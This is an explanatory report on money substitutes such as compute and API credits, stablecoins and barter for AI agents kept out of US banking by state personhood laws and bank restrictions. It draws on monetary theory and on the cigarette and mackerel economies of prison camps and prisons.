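# Compute credits, reputation and barter as substitute money for AI agents excluded from finance

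## What money does, and how AI agents are kept from it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time, such as buying, selling or running software, rather than only answering questions. Under US law an agent cannot own anything, and in October 2026 several of the largest US banks said they would not let outside agents move their customers' money. This exclusion covers less than the headlines suggest, and agents do handle other things that people value and trade, such as processor time, prepaid balances with AI companies, blockchain entries and reputation. People without access to ordinary money have often used substitutes, most famously cigarettes in prisoner-of-war camps. Whether something similar could work for AI agents depends on what money is for and on exactly what agents are excluded from.

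### Money, barter and credit

Economists give money three functions. As a medium of exchange, people accept it in trade because they expect to pass it on. A baker takes a banknote because the miller will take it too. As a store of value, it keeps its purchasing power until someone spends it. Dollars can do this for a month in a drawer, whereas fresh fish would spoil. As a unit of account, it is what people use to state prices and debts, whether or not it changes hands. For example, British auctioneers kept quoting racehorse prices in guineas long after the Royal Mint stopped making guinea coins.

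Different assets can perform different functions of money. In a country with high inflation, a landlord may quote the rent in dollars, collect it in local notes and put the savings into bricks. So it is more useful to ask which functions a substitute performs, and among whom, than whether it "is money".

Barter is trade without money, as when a plumber mends a dentist's sink in return for a filling. Commodity money is a useful good that also circulates as a medium of exchange. In a prison camp, for example, a non-smoker may accept cigarettes because other prisoners will want them.

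A credit is a claim on its issuer, the party that creates it, must honour it and can often cancel it. A shop's gift card, for example, is worth what the shop will exchange for it, and nothing once the shop has closed. Most modern money is credit in this sense, since a bank deposit is a claim on the bank. An API credit is also a claim, in the form of a prepaid balance or quota that an AI company will exchange for the use of its models or machines (an API is the channel through which one program calls on another). The underlying service is compute, the use of processors to run or train AI systems, which providers usually sell by the hour or by the amount of text processed. Compute is useful in itself, but an API credit is only a promise of it, so the holder has to rely on the company to provide it.

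The word "token" has two unrelated meanings here. A language token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one, and providers measure the use of language models in these tokens. Nobody can resell a language token after it has been used. A crypto token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, and its holder can sell it to anyone who will buy it. A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It is therefore also a credit, and its issuer can fail or refuse to redeem it.

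### Whose money an agent spends

Most agents that spend money today spend money that belongs to their principal, the person or firm they act for. For example, when a traveller tells an assistant to buy a train ticket, the card, the bill and the ticket are all hers.

When a developer gives an AI agent a crypto wallet, the balance legally belongs to someone other than the agent, very likely the developer. Some developers nevertheless publish the wallet's address and describe the balance as the agent's own.

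An agent can also have no principal. Its operator may have died, abandoned it or lost control of it, while the software keeps running on machines that somebody has to pay for. This is the rarest situation and the one in which money matters most, because the agent has no principal's account to fall back on and must find another way to pay or stop running when the bill comes due.

Understanding what the various exclusions do in each situation requires separating legal title, a right that courts will enforce, from practical control, the ability to move the asset. A thief who has learned a card's PIN has control without title, while a child with a trust fund has title to money they can't move.

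Anyone with the password to a bank account can give instructions, but the bank can refuse them, freeze the account and in some cases reverse payments already made. Crypto tokens are controlled with a private key, a long secret number that signs transfers. The network's computers check the signature but not who or what produced it, so an agent that can use the key can spend the tokens, even where no court would call it their owner. However, whoever runs the machine on which the agent stores its key can usually read the key too, or switch the machine off.

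### The state laws and bills

The state laws affect title to property by denying AI systems legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes these laws, gives the fullest account of them. Bills have been introduced in 12 states since 2022, and four states have enacted bans: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024, and Tennessee. Idaho's ban came before ChatGPT and had little to do with AI. It was a short law that denied personhood to environmental entities, inanimate objects, animals and AI systems, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights.

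These laws took away very little, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to the same source, their main effect is to stop judges in those four states, who can arguably make law under the American common-law system, from recognising an AI system as a person. The laws do not settle whether something that is not a person may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person and can own property and open accounts.

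Bills in Ohio and Missouri went into much more detail. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny that AI systems are legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. All assets that an AI system generates or manages would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The bill would also void any appointment of an AI system as a corporate officer, director or manager. The Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* and its Senate companion, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, have nearly the same clauses.

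Neither state has enacted them. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and by the spring of 2026 the committee had not reported the bill to the House. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends in December 2026, and passage now looks unlikely. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and would probably not get any by the deadline. In Missouri, a House committee backed the bill 10 to 0. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) is a second favourable report, by 9 to 0, on 30 March 2026. The bill lapsed when the legislature adjourned.

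The texts that name bank accounts and digital assets are not law, and the four that are law rely on a general denial of personhood. If Ohio's bill passed, it would not affect an agent buying a train ticket for its principal, since the money was always the principal's. For an agent with "its own" wallet, the bill would settle who owns the assets, but the agent would still hold the key. The bill's use of the word "controlling" is odd, because a court would have to hold that an AI system cannot control a digital asset even though anyone with a browser could watch the asset move.

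An agent with no principal would expose a weakness in the bill's drafting. Three different people may develop, deploy and operate an agent, and the bill does not rank them. If the developer is anonymous and the operator is dead, the bill assigns the agent's assets to someone nobody can find.

### The banks' limits of October 2026

Banks restrict agents' control over accounts, and these restrictions have had more practical effect than the statutes. They were prompted by Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that three of the largest US banks announced limits within about a month of the launch. Citigroup does not allow third-party agents to log into customer accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while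 it works out who is liable for payments an AI system authorises. JPMorgan Chase will keep outside agents out of its systems at least until its own protective tools are ready.

Other firms took similar positions. The brokerage Charles Schwab was turning Muse away dozens of times a week (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026), and Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, adds Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley. Some banks on Daly's list have blocked outside agents completely, while others have only restricted them. At Citigroup, for instance, customers can still give certain outside services read-only access to their account information, so an agent working through one of these services can see the balance but not spend it.

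The banks gave several reasons for excluding agents. The strongest is that a bank cannot tell whether the customer asked for a transfer or the agent came up with it, because the instruction arrives with the right password either way. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication, told Daly that limiting access is the right call until agents carry verifiable credentials. His organisation is working on digital identities that would let an agent show who authorised it and the limits of that authority. If they work, this reason for exclusion should weaken.

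Liability is the next reason. When customers hand over their own login, the resulting transactions do not count as unauthorised, according to a banking source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), and the law is not yet clear about who must bear the loss. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an email in which the bank asked customers not to share credentials with AI assistants and warned that they could be responsible for the consequences, subject to consumer-protection law. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and customers to be able to trace funds that an agent has moved.

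Banks also stand to lose money if agents move their customers' deposits. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that assistants could sweep idle household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, when the average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Cheap deposits also fund lending, so the banks' worry is not purely selfish, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But a bank with that much at stake has a reason to block even well-behaved agents. JPMorgan, as PYMNTS also reports, is building its own cash-sweeping tool, Smart Cash, which suggests that the objection is to other companies' agents at least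 as much as to agents in general.

Banks may not be stopping much agent activity, though the amount is hard to determine. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said that he gets a daily count of blocked agents and that "it's not many". In the same Dunya News story, a person familiar with the matter said that Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, found that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal unlikely soon. However, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) describes an investigation by the news site Axios in which major banks said they were detecting agents inside customers' accounts. Many of those agents got in because the customer had given them a username and password, against the bank's terms of service.

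### Paying without a bank login

Agents can also pay without using a bank's website. x402, an open protocol launched by the crypto exchange Coinbase in 2025, builds payment into ordinary web requests. When an agent requests a dataset or a model's answer, the server can reply with a price, a payment address and the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent's software signs a stablecoin transfer for that price and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server delivers what was requested after it, or a payment service acting for it, checks the payment.

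To pay in stablecoins, an agent needs a key and a balance, but no account in anyone's name. A principal who wants an agent to buy data at a fraction of a cent a time can put twenty dollars' worth of stablecoins in a wallet for it. If the agent misbehaves, the principal loses the twenty dollars. For such agents, exclusion from banking is only an inconvenience, because they can still pay any seller who takes stablecoins.

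Yet x402 still depends on regulated finance. The principal has usually bought the stablecoins from an exchange that checks customers' identities, and a seller who wants dollars has to use a similar firm. Both transactions are conversion points, where someone exchanges a substitute for ordinary money or goods and a gatekeeper can refuse. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can also freeze the tokens at a given address. An agent with no principal could earn and spend stablecoins as long as no issuer froze them, but it could not safely depend on them for the long term.

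Agents that have principals thus have partial access to regulated money, while access is much less secure for agents that have none. The rest of this report covers whether anything else could replace regulated money for these agents. The candidates are compute and API credits, crypto tokens tied to compute, reputation, attention and direct barter, and each may perform one of money's functions and fail at the others. The report also covers whether excluding agents from finance would push them towards such substitutes, or whether they would keep borrowing a human's account.

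## How a good comes to be used as money

Barter requires two people who each have what the other wants. Economists call this a double coincidence of wants, and the difficulty of finding one is their usual explanation for why people use money. Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright (2017), in *Liquidity*, a survey of monetary theory, mention a case for crediting this idea to Paulus, a Roman jurist of the second century.

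### The arithmetic of barter

Suppose the people of a town make ten goods, all equally common and equally wanted, and meet at random. A potter wants shoes. The next person she meets has a 1 in 10 chance of having shoes to offer, and a person with shoes has a 1 in 10 chance of wanting a pot. The chance of a trade at each meeting is therefore 1 in 100, so she needs 100 meetings on average to get her shoes.

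Now suppose that everyone in the town accepts salt. The potter looks for anyone who wants a pot, which takes about ten meetings, and sells it for salt. Then she looks for anyone with shoes to sell, which takes about ten more. She has her shoes after about 20 meetings instead of 100.

With n goods, barter takes about n² meetings, while trade through one accepted good takes about 2n. Money saves no meetings when there are only two goods, but with 100 goods it cuts them from about 10,000 to about 200. Money therefore matters more as people specialise, a connection that *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) models formally.

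The 2n figure is too low because it assumes that everyone who wants a pot has salt to pay with. *Monetary theory* (2015), a set of lecture slides on the 1993 model, assumes that half the population carries money and that there are 100 goods. The chance of a deal in each meeting is then about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 under barter. A sale followed by a purchase takes around 400 meetings, which is twice the 2n estimate but a twenty-fifth of the number needed under barter.

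The potter could also do without money by giving a pot to anyone who wants one and trusting that somebody will later give her something she wants. Lagos and colleagues show that this would work better than money if people could bind themselves to their promises, or if everyone always learned who had broken one. Some economists therefore treat money as a substitute for a shared memory, an idea the section on reputation returns to.

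### Menger and the most saleable good

*On the Origins of Money*, published by the Austrian economist Carl Menger in 1892, gives an answer to why the town settled on salt, and most later theory builds on it. People usually sell a good for less than they paid for it, and the size of the loss varies enormously. A corn dealer who has to sell today loses a few pence, while someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts may lose most of what they cost. Menger thought economists had gone wrong by assuming that anyone can swap any good for any other at the going rate.

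Menger used the term saleableness for how easily an owner can dispose of a good at any time at a normal price. In his account, many people must want the good and have something to pay with, and the supply must be small relative to the want. It also helps if the good can be divided into small amounts, is cheap to transport, lasts and costs little to store. Legal and social limits on trading a good make it less saleable.

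In Menger's argument, a man brings something to market that hardly anyone wants, and nobody who wants it has what he needs. He can still trade it for something he doesn't need but that is easier to sell, which leaves him closer to getting what he needs. A few shrewd traders notice this first, and others copy them when they see that it works. The easily sold good now attracts demand from traders as well as users, which makes it still easier to sell. Eventually everyone accepts it without anyone having decreed it, and its difference from other goods, at first one of degree, becomes one of kind. Menger accepted that states later improved money by minting coins of known weight, but he denied that they had invented it.

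Many historians and sociologists don't believe that money arose from barter in this way. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (Ferraciolli and Araújo, 2025) reviews the objections, including those of the sociologist Geoffrey Ingham and the anthropologist David Graeber. Ingham holds that money is fundamentally a relation of credit and debt, and that stating and settling debts is more essential to it than exchange. The objection that the barter story is unhistorical seems fair. Menger rejected the theory that rulers created money, partly because no record of such an event survives, but he had no record of traders gradually adopting salt or silver either.

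How the first money arose matters less for people who already know what money is and have lost access to it. A prisoner who used banknotes until his capture already knows the advantages of indirect exchange, so Menger's account only has to describe which good he and his neighbours would pick. Ingham's view of money as credit is a bigger problem for applying this account to API credits, because they are also credit and depend on an issuer who could break its promise, unlike Menger's salt and silver.

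### A miller, a fisher and a salt-maker

Menger's account leaves open whether people would ever accept a good that is worse to hold because others take it. Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright answered this question in *On money as a medium of exchange* (1989), using a model small enough to follow by hand. They number their goods, but names make the trades easier to picture.

There are three kinds of trader, in equal numbers. The miller makes flour and wants salt, the fisher makes fish and wants flour, and the salt-maker makes salt and wants fish. No two of them can barter their own products and both get what they want. The fisher wants the miller's flour, for instance, but the miller has no use for fish. If everyone refuses goods they don't personally want, nobody trades.

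Each trader can store one unit at a time. Salt is the least trouble to store, flour is more trouble and fish is the most. Every day each trader meets one other at random, and they swap one unit for one unit if both agree. Whoever gets the good they want consumes it at once and makes another unit of their own product. A trader's only real decision is whether to accept the third good, which they neither make nor want.

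Two of the three traders have an easy choice. The fisher has fish, the hardest good to store, so he gladly swaps it for salt, which is easier to store and which millers want. The salt-maker already has the easiest good to store and won't trade it for flour. The miller's choice is harder. Fish would be harder for her to store than flour, but any salt-maker she met would take it in exchange for salt.

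Kiyotaki and Wright found two equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone. In what they call the fundamental equilibrium, the miller refuses fish, so the fisher sells fish to the salt-maker for salt, then trades the salt to the miller for flour. Salt, the easiest good to store, is the only money, and fishers act as middlemen. In the speculative equilibrium, the miller also accepts fish and trades it to a salt-maker. Fish then circulates alongside salt, although it is the hardest of the three goods to store.

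The outcome depends on how much more fish costs to store than flour. *More on money as a medium of exchange* (Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) gives the exact limits. Suppose a unit of salt is worth 60 to the miller, after allowing for a day's wait. If she holds fish, she needs to meet a salt-maker, and her chance is 1 in 3. If she holds flour, she needs to meet a fisher who has salt. When other millers refuse fish, half of the fishers have salt, so her chance is 1 in 6. Holding fish therefore raises her daily chance of getting salt from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3, which is worth 10 to her. If fish costs over 10 a day more to store than flour, she should refuse it.

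When every miller accepts fish, about 29% of millers are carrying fish instead of flour, so fishers with salt take longer to find flour and keep their salt longer. The share of fishers with salt rises from half to about 59%, which improves a miller's chances of trading flour directly for salt and reduces the advantage of holding fish to about 8.3. If the extra cost of holding fish is below that, all millers accept it.

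When the extra cost is between 8.3 and 10, neither pattern is stable, because each miller would do better to accept fish if all the others refuse it and to refuse it if they all accept. Kehoe and colleagues show that the market can settle with only some millers accepting fish. At an extra cost of 9, about half do. They also found equilibria in which acceptance rises and falls in cycles even though the goods and the people stay the same.

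In the model, people will accept a worse good if it is easier to pass on, within limits that depend on how much sooner it gets them what they want. Lagos and colleagues point out that the salt-maker does best of the three in the fundamental equilibrium, because his product is the easiest to store and the easiest to spend. Anyone who produces a good that could become money therefore has a reason to want it adopted.

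### What the goods themselves don't settle

When salt is the easiest good to keep, storage costs mostly determine the result. If flour is instead the easiest to keep, followed by salt and then fish, Lagos and colleagues find that two equilibria are possible in the same town for some storage costs. In one, flour and salt circulate. In the other, salt and fish circulate, and the salt-maker refuses flour even though it is the best good to store. Both are stable, and the outcome depends on what people expect of each other. That outcome may not be a good one. Kiyotaki and Wright found that adding a currency with no use of its own can leave people better off than commodity money does.

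In computer simulations, traders' expectations alone can turn a good into money. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, by Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues, describes a simulation in which traders remember how often others have asked for each product. They sometimes accept a product they already have, and are more likely to do so if others have often requested it. *Competition of Commodities for the Status of Money in an Agent–based Model*, by Gębarowski, Drożdż and colleagues (2014), describes a related simulation with 50 traders and 50 goods, all equally easy to store. The traders pooled their opinions as they dealt with one another, and began to want any good whose standing had risen far enough. One good usually came to dominate, but not permanently. Typically two goods alternated as money, for spells that lasted from a few rounds to many thousands. These traders follow very crude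 rules, so the results reveal little about real markets, but they suggest that money backed only by habit can lose its place without any outside shock.

Human volunteers have also played the 1989 model in laboratories. In the experiments that Lagos and colleagues cite, they had little trouble finding the fundamental equilibrium but were reluctant to take the costlier good for speculative reasons. A later experiment showed that they can learn to, so people seem to need some experience before they accept an inconvenient good purely to pass it on.

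Which goods become money also depends on whether traders meet at random. When economists reworked the model so that traders could choose whom to meet, with equal numbers in each trade, salt was the only money left in the class of outcomes they studied. The fisher could now bring salt to the miller every second day, so the miller no longer needed fish as insurance against bad luck. Software agents can often look up a trading partner in a directory, so they may have less reason than the miller to hold an awkward good just because it is easy to pass on.

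### Goods that people also consume

In the 1989 model, traders consume one good and pass on another, so they never have to choose between using a good and spending it. A smoker in a prison camp has to decide whether to smoke or trade each cigarette. Burdett, Trejos and Wright's *Cigarette Money* (2001) analyses how goods can become money, as cigarettes did in prisoner-of-war camps. The economist R. A. Radford wrote the classic description of those camps.

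They find that whether a good circulates, and at what value, depends on how specialised people are, how hard it is to find a trading partner, the properties of the good and how much fiat money people have. Fiat money, such as a modern banknote, is useless in itself and nobody promises to redeem it. In some of their equilibria, but not all, the total amount of money, commodity and fiat together, doesn't depend on the amount of fiat money, so if notes disappear, the commodity fully replaces them. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who expects substitutes to appear when people lose access to ordinary money.

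The pleasure of smoking a cigarette determines its exchange value in some equilibria but not in others. Imagine a prisoner who enjoys a cigarette as much as two slices of bread. If a cigarette buys only one slice, he smokes it. Others do the same, so cigarettes become scarce and their price rises. If a cigarette buys three slices, he spends it. As long as some prisoners are close to indifferent between smoking and spending, the price can't move far from what a smoke is worth to them. But if a cigarette buys ten slices, nobody smokes, and its price depends on what prisoners expect others to give for it, much as with a banknote. If those expectations change, prisoners who saved cigarettes at that price can lose most of their savings, but not everything, because they can still smoke the cigarettes.

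An earlier version, *Cigarette Money* (1999), also allows for goods of uneven quality and considers Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If a good cigarette and a stale one both buy a slice of bread, a sensible prisoner smokes the good one and spends the stale one. The units in circulation therefore tend to be the worst that people will still accept, and whoever takes them has to check their quality.

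### Six questions for any candidate

These theories suggest six questions to ask of anything that might do money's work.

1. Can the holder transfer it without permission? The miller needs only the consent of the person in front of her. A rail pass with its owner's photograph on it may be worth hundreds of pounds, but she can't pay a plumber with it.

2. Does it keep its value? The miller's fish shows that a medium of exchange can be somewhat costly to hold, provided that people pass it on quickly. Savers need something better, because a loss that hardly matters over a day becomes serious over a year.

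3. Can the recipient check it cheaply? Menger noted that gold and silver have a distinctive colour and ring, and take a stamp that vouches for their weight. Few people can tell a diamond from a good imitation, so a seller would need a jeweller at her elbow.

4. Can it be divided? A farmer with one cow can't buy a loaf, a coat and a haircut from three different people. The 1989 model avoids this difficulty by having traders swap everything one for one, which also means that it has no prices in the ordinary sense.

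5. Do outsiders want it? If people beyond the circle of traders will use the thing or buy it with ordinary money, its value has a floor. Without such a floor everything depends on expectations, and Lagos and colleagues show that for fiat money there is always an equilibrium in which nobody accepts it.

6. Can an issuer cancel it? Salt has no issuer, so Menger had no reason to ask. For credits it may be the most important question, and there is an awkward trade-off in it. Lagos and colleagues explain that nobody would work for a note from an anonymous issuer, since anyone could print such notes for themselves. People accept notes from an issuer whom others can identify and hold to account, but an issuer of that kind may also be able to refuse, dilute or cancel them.

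How much each answer matters depends on the job, so adding them up to get a score would be a mistake. A good that its owner can't transfer is useless as a medium of exchange, but it may still store value well if she plans to use it herself.

*Complementary Currencies and Liquidity* (Frasser and Lebeau, 2023) describes coca-growing villages in Colombia where pesos are scarce and people use coca-base, the main ingredient of cocaine, for everyday payments. Coca-base does well on several of the questions. People can pass it on without anyone's permission, although the law forbids it, and a shopkeeper can weigh out small amounts. It also has no issuer who could cancel it. The police can seize one villager's stock, but they can't void everybody's at once.

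A shopkeeper can't judge the purity of coca-base by eye, so he probably has to rely on knowing the customer or on a test. Outsiders want it for a single illegal trade, and if the traffickers stop coming, its value in the village shop is likely to fall. It is much worse as money than the peso, but it circulates because the villagers have too few pesos to trade with.

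## Cigarettes, tinned fish and prepaid codes in camps and prisons

Unlike the Colombian villagers, prisoners of war in German camps in the 1940s had official money, the German Reichsmark. But the camp canteen sold very little for Reichsmarks, so they hardly circulated except to settle gambling debts, and the prisoners used cigarettes instead.

R. A. Radford, who lived in this economy, left his studies at Cambridge to join the British army and became a prisoner in Libya in 1942. Frances Woolley, an economist at Carleton University, recounts that he finished his degree after the war and went on to a career at the International Monetary Fund. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945), published within months of his release, describes how cigarettes became money and how they repeatedly failed as money.

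### From gifts to cigarette prices

Radford spent most of his captivity in officers' camps, which usually held 1,200 to 2,500 people. The officers did not work for the Germans, so they earned no wages. The Germans issued basic rations, and the Red Cross sent tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, beef, chocolate, sugar and cigarettes. Everyone received about the same amount of these supplies, but parcels from home varied with the sender and the post.

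At first, prisoners gave away what they did not want. They soon decided trading was fairer, and a non-smoker would give a friend his cigarettes in return for the friend's chocolate. In a transit camp in Italy, prisoners told a story about a padre who set off with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with both, plus a complete Red Cross parcel. Prices varied from hut to hut because few people visited the other huts, so a man who walked round them all could make a profit at each stop.

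After about a month the prisoners reached a permanent camp, where they quoted all prices in cigarettes. At first men wandered through the huts calling out offers such as "cheese for seven". This was chaotic, so they put up a notice board in every hut, where people wrote what they wanted and offered, and crossed off completed deals. Everyone could then see the going prices, and even non-smokers became willing to sell for cigarettes and spend them later. In Germany the prisoners also set up a shop, under the senior British officer, that accepted only cigarettes. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes, laundrymen charged two a garment, and a good pastel portrait cost 30.

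The notice boards mattered nearly as much as the cigarettes. Transit camps also had cigarettes but were too disorganised for proper boards, and the price of a tin of salmon there could differ by two cigarettes in 20 between one end of a hut and the other.

Prisoners also stated debts in cigarettes. Someone might sell a treacle ration for four cigarettes now or five next week, which is 25% interest for the week. Radford thought credit was involved in perhaps most transactions, which gives some support to Ingham's view that debts are at least as central to money as exchange is. Cigarettes therefore served all three functions of money, and worked well as long as the Red Cross kept sending more.

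### What smoking did to prices

A prisoner who smoked a cigarette destroyed a unit of the camp's money. The Red Cross issued 50 or 25 cigarettes per man per week, and the stock grew when prisoners smoked fewer than they received and shrank when they smoked more.

The men in a hypothetical camp of 2,000 smoke an average of five cigarettes a day each, or 70,000 a week in total. A weekly issue of 50 per man adds 100,000 cigarettes, so the camp's stock grows by 30,000 a week, while an issue of 25 adds 50,000 and the stock shrinks by 20,000. If the issue stops, a reserve of 70 cigarettes per man lasts two weeks.

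Radford found that when cigarettes ran short, prisoners would sooner go without food than smoke less. Smokers offered their jam and bread for fewer and fewer cigarettes, so prices fell. Prisoners who had saved cigarettes could buy more with them, and the others resented them for it. Trade shrank, and more of it went back to barter. Then several hundred thousand cigarettes might arrive within a fortnight, and prices would soar.

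Expectations could move prices even when the supply of cigarettes had not changed. Early one morning in March 1945, Radford sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes because of a rumour that parcels were coming. Nobody had previously been willing to pay three. By ten o'clock the camp had heard a denial of the rumour, and nobody would buy treacle even for two.

Prices changed even when the supplies of goods and money fell by the same proportion. In August 1944, the supplies of food parcels and cigarettes both halved. Food became slightly cheaper because smokers still wanted to smoke, though prisoners had expected prices to stay the same. Bread, however, became more expensive, and some people who had agreed to supply it for cigarettes broke their contracts.

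Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945, and food parcels in February. The shop gave out its capital of several thousand cigarettes, with no noticeable effect. Some laundrymen stopped work, while others wanted to be paid in pounds or Reichsmarks. Food and cigarettes sold for high prices in pounds, which Radford had not seen before. The prisoners who accepted pounds probably expected to go home soon. American troops reached the camp on 12 April.

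### Thin cigarettes

Cigarettes also suffered from Gresham's law, and the popular brands rarely appeared in trade. This did little harm until hand-rolled cigarettes came into use.

The Red Cross sometimes issued pipe tobacco instead of cigarettes, at one ounce for every 25 cigarettes, and prisoners traded it at the same rate. But an ounce made 30 hand-rolled cigarettes, so a prisoner could swap 25 factory-made cigarettes for an ounce, roll 30 and spend them at full value, a gain of 20%. At these rates, each rolled cigarette contained a sixth less tobacco than a factory-made one.

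Prisoners could also make thinner cigarettes from the tobacco in their factory-made ones, and did so often enough that factory-made cigarettes virtually disappeared from trade. For a time, buyers and sellers could no longer use cigarettes without discussing them. Sellers could not safely quote a price in cigarettes, because they had to inspect each one, and they rejected the thin ones or demanded extra. Processor time would have the same weakness if traders priced every hour alike and sellers could supply it on slower machines.

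### The Bully Mark

Food and cigarettes were plentiful in the summer of 1944, and the camp's entertainments committee opened a restaurant with a band and variety acts. The restaurant first sold meals for cigarettes, but this left it exposed to the next shortage, and heavy smokers were unlikely to spend their cigarettes on dinner. The restaurant and the shop therefore introduced a paper note called the Bully Mark, after "bully", the soldiers' word for tinned beef.

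The shop bought food from prisoners with these notes, paying 45 for a tin of milk, for example. Each note was worth one cigarette, and the shop and restaurant accepted notes and cigarettes equally. The organisers backed every note with food because they expected the camp to break up soon and knew they would have to redeem them all. Nobody could smoke the notes, and there was a good restaurant to spend them in. For a short time people accepted them all over the camp, and Radford thought they might replace cigarettes as money.

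After the supply cuts and bombing of the camp in August, the restaurant closed for a while. Prisoners no longer wanted to exchange scarce food for notes that bought snacks and tea. The shop filled with dried fruit, chocolate and sugar that the restaurant could not buy.

The shop could not lower its prices in notes to match the market. If it had paid 45 notes for a tin and then sold it for 36, the other nine notes would have had no goods backing them. But prices in cigarettes changed all the time. Suppose the shop lists a tin of milk and a box of dried fruit at 45 notes each, while outside the shop the milk still sells for 45 cigarettes but the fruit now sells for only 36. People with notes buy the milk first, and nobody brings in more because they would rather have cigarettes. When only fruit is left, 45 notes buy something worth 36 cigarettes, so a note is worth four-fifths of a cigarette.

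The fruit prices are invented, but the Bully Mark did fall to four-fifths of a cigarette and then further, until only the restaurant would accept it. The officers had also tried to control prices across the camp by crossing out notices with prices more than 5% away from a recommended scale. Sellers moved to the black market, and the officers eventually gave up.

The restaurant closed for good in the new year, and the organisers repaid all the noteholders in cups of coffee or in prunes. Radford says that the noteholders lost nothing in market value, but those who had given up jam or biscuits for their notes were aggrieved. Full backing had guaranteed them some food, but they could not choose which, and the backing did not fix a note's value in cigarettes. A crypto token backed by computing time could disappoint its holders in the same way if only unpopular machines were left when they redeemed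 it.

### Whether the prisoners invented money

Textbooks often use Radford's camp to illustrate Menger's account of money arising spontaneously from trade. Christine Desan, a Harvard law professor, rejects that use of the camp in *Coin Reconsidered* (2010). She argues that a community normally has to settle who keeps order, who gets which resources and who pays for the currency. Outsiders had settled all of this in the camp, since the Germans ran it and the Red Cross delivered free cigarettes in standard sizes. Desan adds that cigarettes may have been the only bribe guards reliably accepted, which would have made them more attractive than other goods.

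In *Was “Cigarette-Money” in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity Money Origination?*, Matthew Berg builds on Desan's argument. He points out that the prisoners had grown up using money and were only re-creating it. He also compares their addiction to taxation. People accept a state's currency because they need it to pay taxes, and prisoners accepted cigarettes because smokers always needed them. He sees the bribes as a kind of tax too. Berg quotes the economist Robert P. Murphy, who disagrees and finds nothing in Radford's account that conflicts with the standard story of money's origin.

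Desan and Berg have the better case on the origin of money. Radford claimed that the camp economy arose "not by conscious imitation", which is hard to believe of men who had used money all their lives. One of them ran a coffee stall and for a time employed a chartered accountant. The camp can't be evidence that people with no experience of money would invent it, though Murphy may be right that it fits the standard story.

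The argument about bribes is much weaker than the comparison with addiction. Guards did take cigarettes, but the German soldier who drove the ration wagon traded his bread for chocolate. Most prisoners also probably never had to pay a bribe, which makes bribes unlike taxes.

Desan also overstates the outsiders' part in choosing the currency. The Red Cross sent cigarettes for smoking, along with tins that also came in standard sizes, and the prisoners chose cigarettes as their money. When their senior officers backed a different currency, the Bully Mark, the prisoners abandoned it within months.

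The camp is a good comparison for AI agents for the reason Berg gives. Like the prisoners, agents that learn from human writing would not have to discover the idea of money. Desan's point about supply applies to agents more directly. Cigarettes worked as money only while an outside organisation kept sending them, and the prisoners could do nothing when it stopped.

### Mackerel

American prisoners have an advantage over those Radford described, because they can buy their substitute money from the prison shop, known as the commissary. They may not hold cash. Their wages and any money from relatives go into what *Prison Banking*, in the *California Law Review*, describes as inmate trust accounts, which resemble bank accounts but are controlled by prison administrators. Prisoners can use their balances to buy food or make phone calls, but not to pay each other directly.

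Prisoners used to pay each other in cigarettes. Scheck (2008), in *Mackerel Economics in Prison Leads to Appreciation for Oily Fillets*, reported that inmates in much of the federal system had switched to mackerel. The fish first came in tins, then in foil pouches because wardens worried that prisoners would make knives from the tins. He dated the switch to about 2004, when federal prisons prohibited smoking. The Marshall Project's *The Case for Smoking in Prison* (2015) gives later dates, with tobacco leaving the prison shops in 2006 and a formal ban on smoking and possession in January 2015. The dates may differ because prisons withdrew tobacco gradually. A man released in 2003 told Scheck that inmates were already moving to mackerel because they knew cigarettes were going away.

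A pouch of mackerel, or "mack", cost about a dollar, so prisoners could easily convert prices. A haircut was two macks. Smoking cigarettes had reduced the money supply, but eating mackerel did so very little, because few people apart from weightlifters after protein wanted to eat it. One importer sold more than $1 million worth to federal prison shops in 2007, while even discount stores outside could hardly sell it.

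This lack of outside demand made mackerel a risky way to save, though it was a useful medium of exchange. Prisoners nearing release could not redeem their macks for cash, so they had to trade them or give them away before they left. Prison staff also limited how much food an inmate could stockpile, and could put inmates they caught bartering in isolation or take away their good-behaviour credit.

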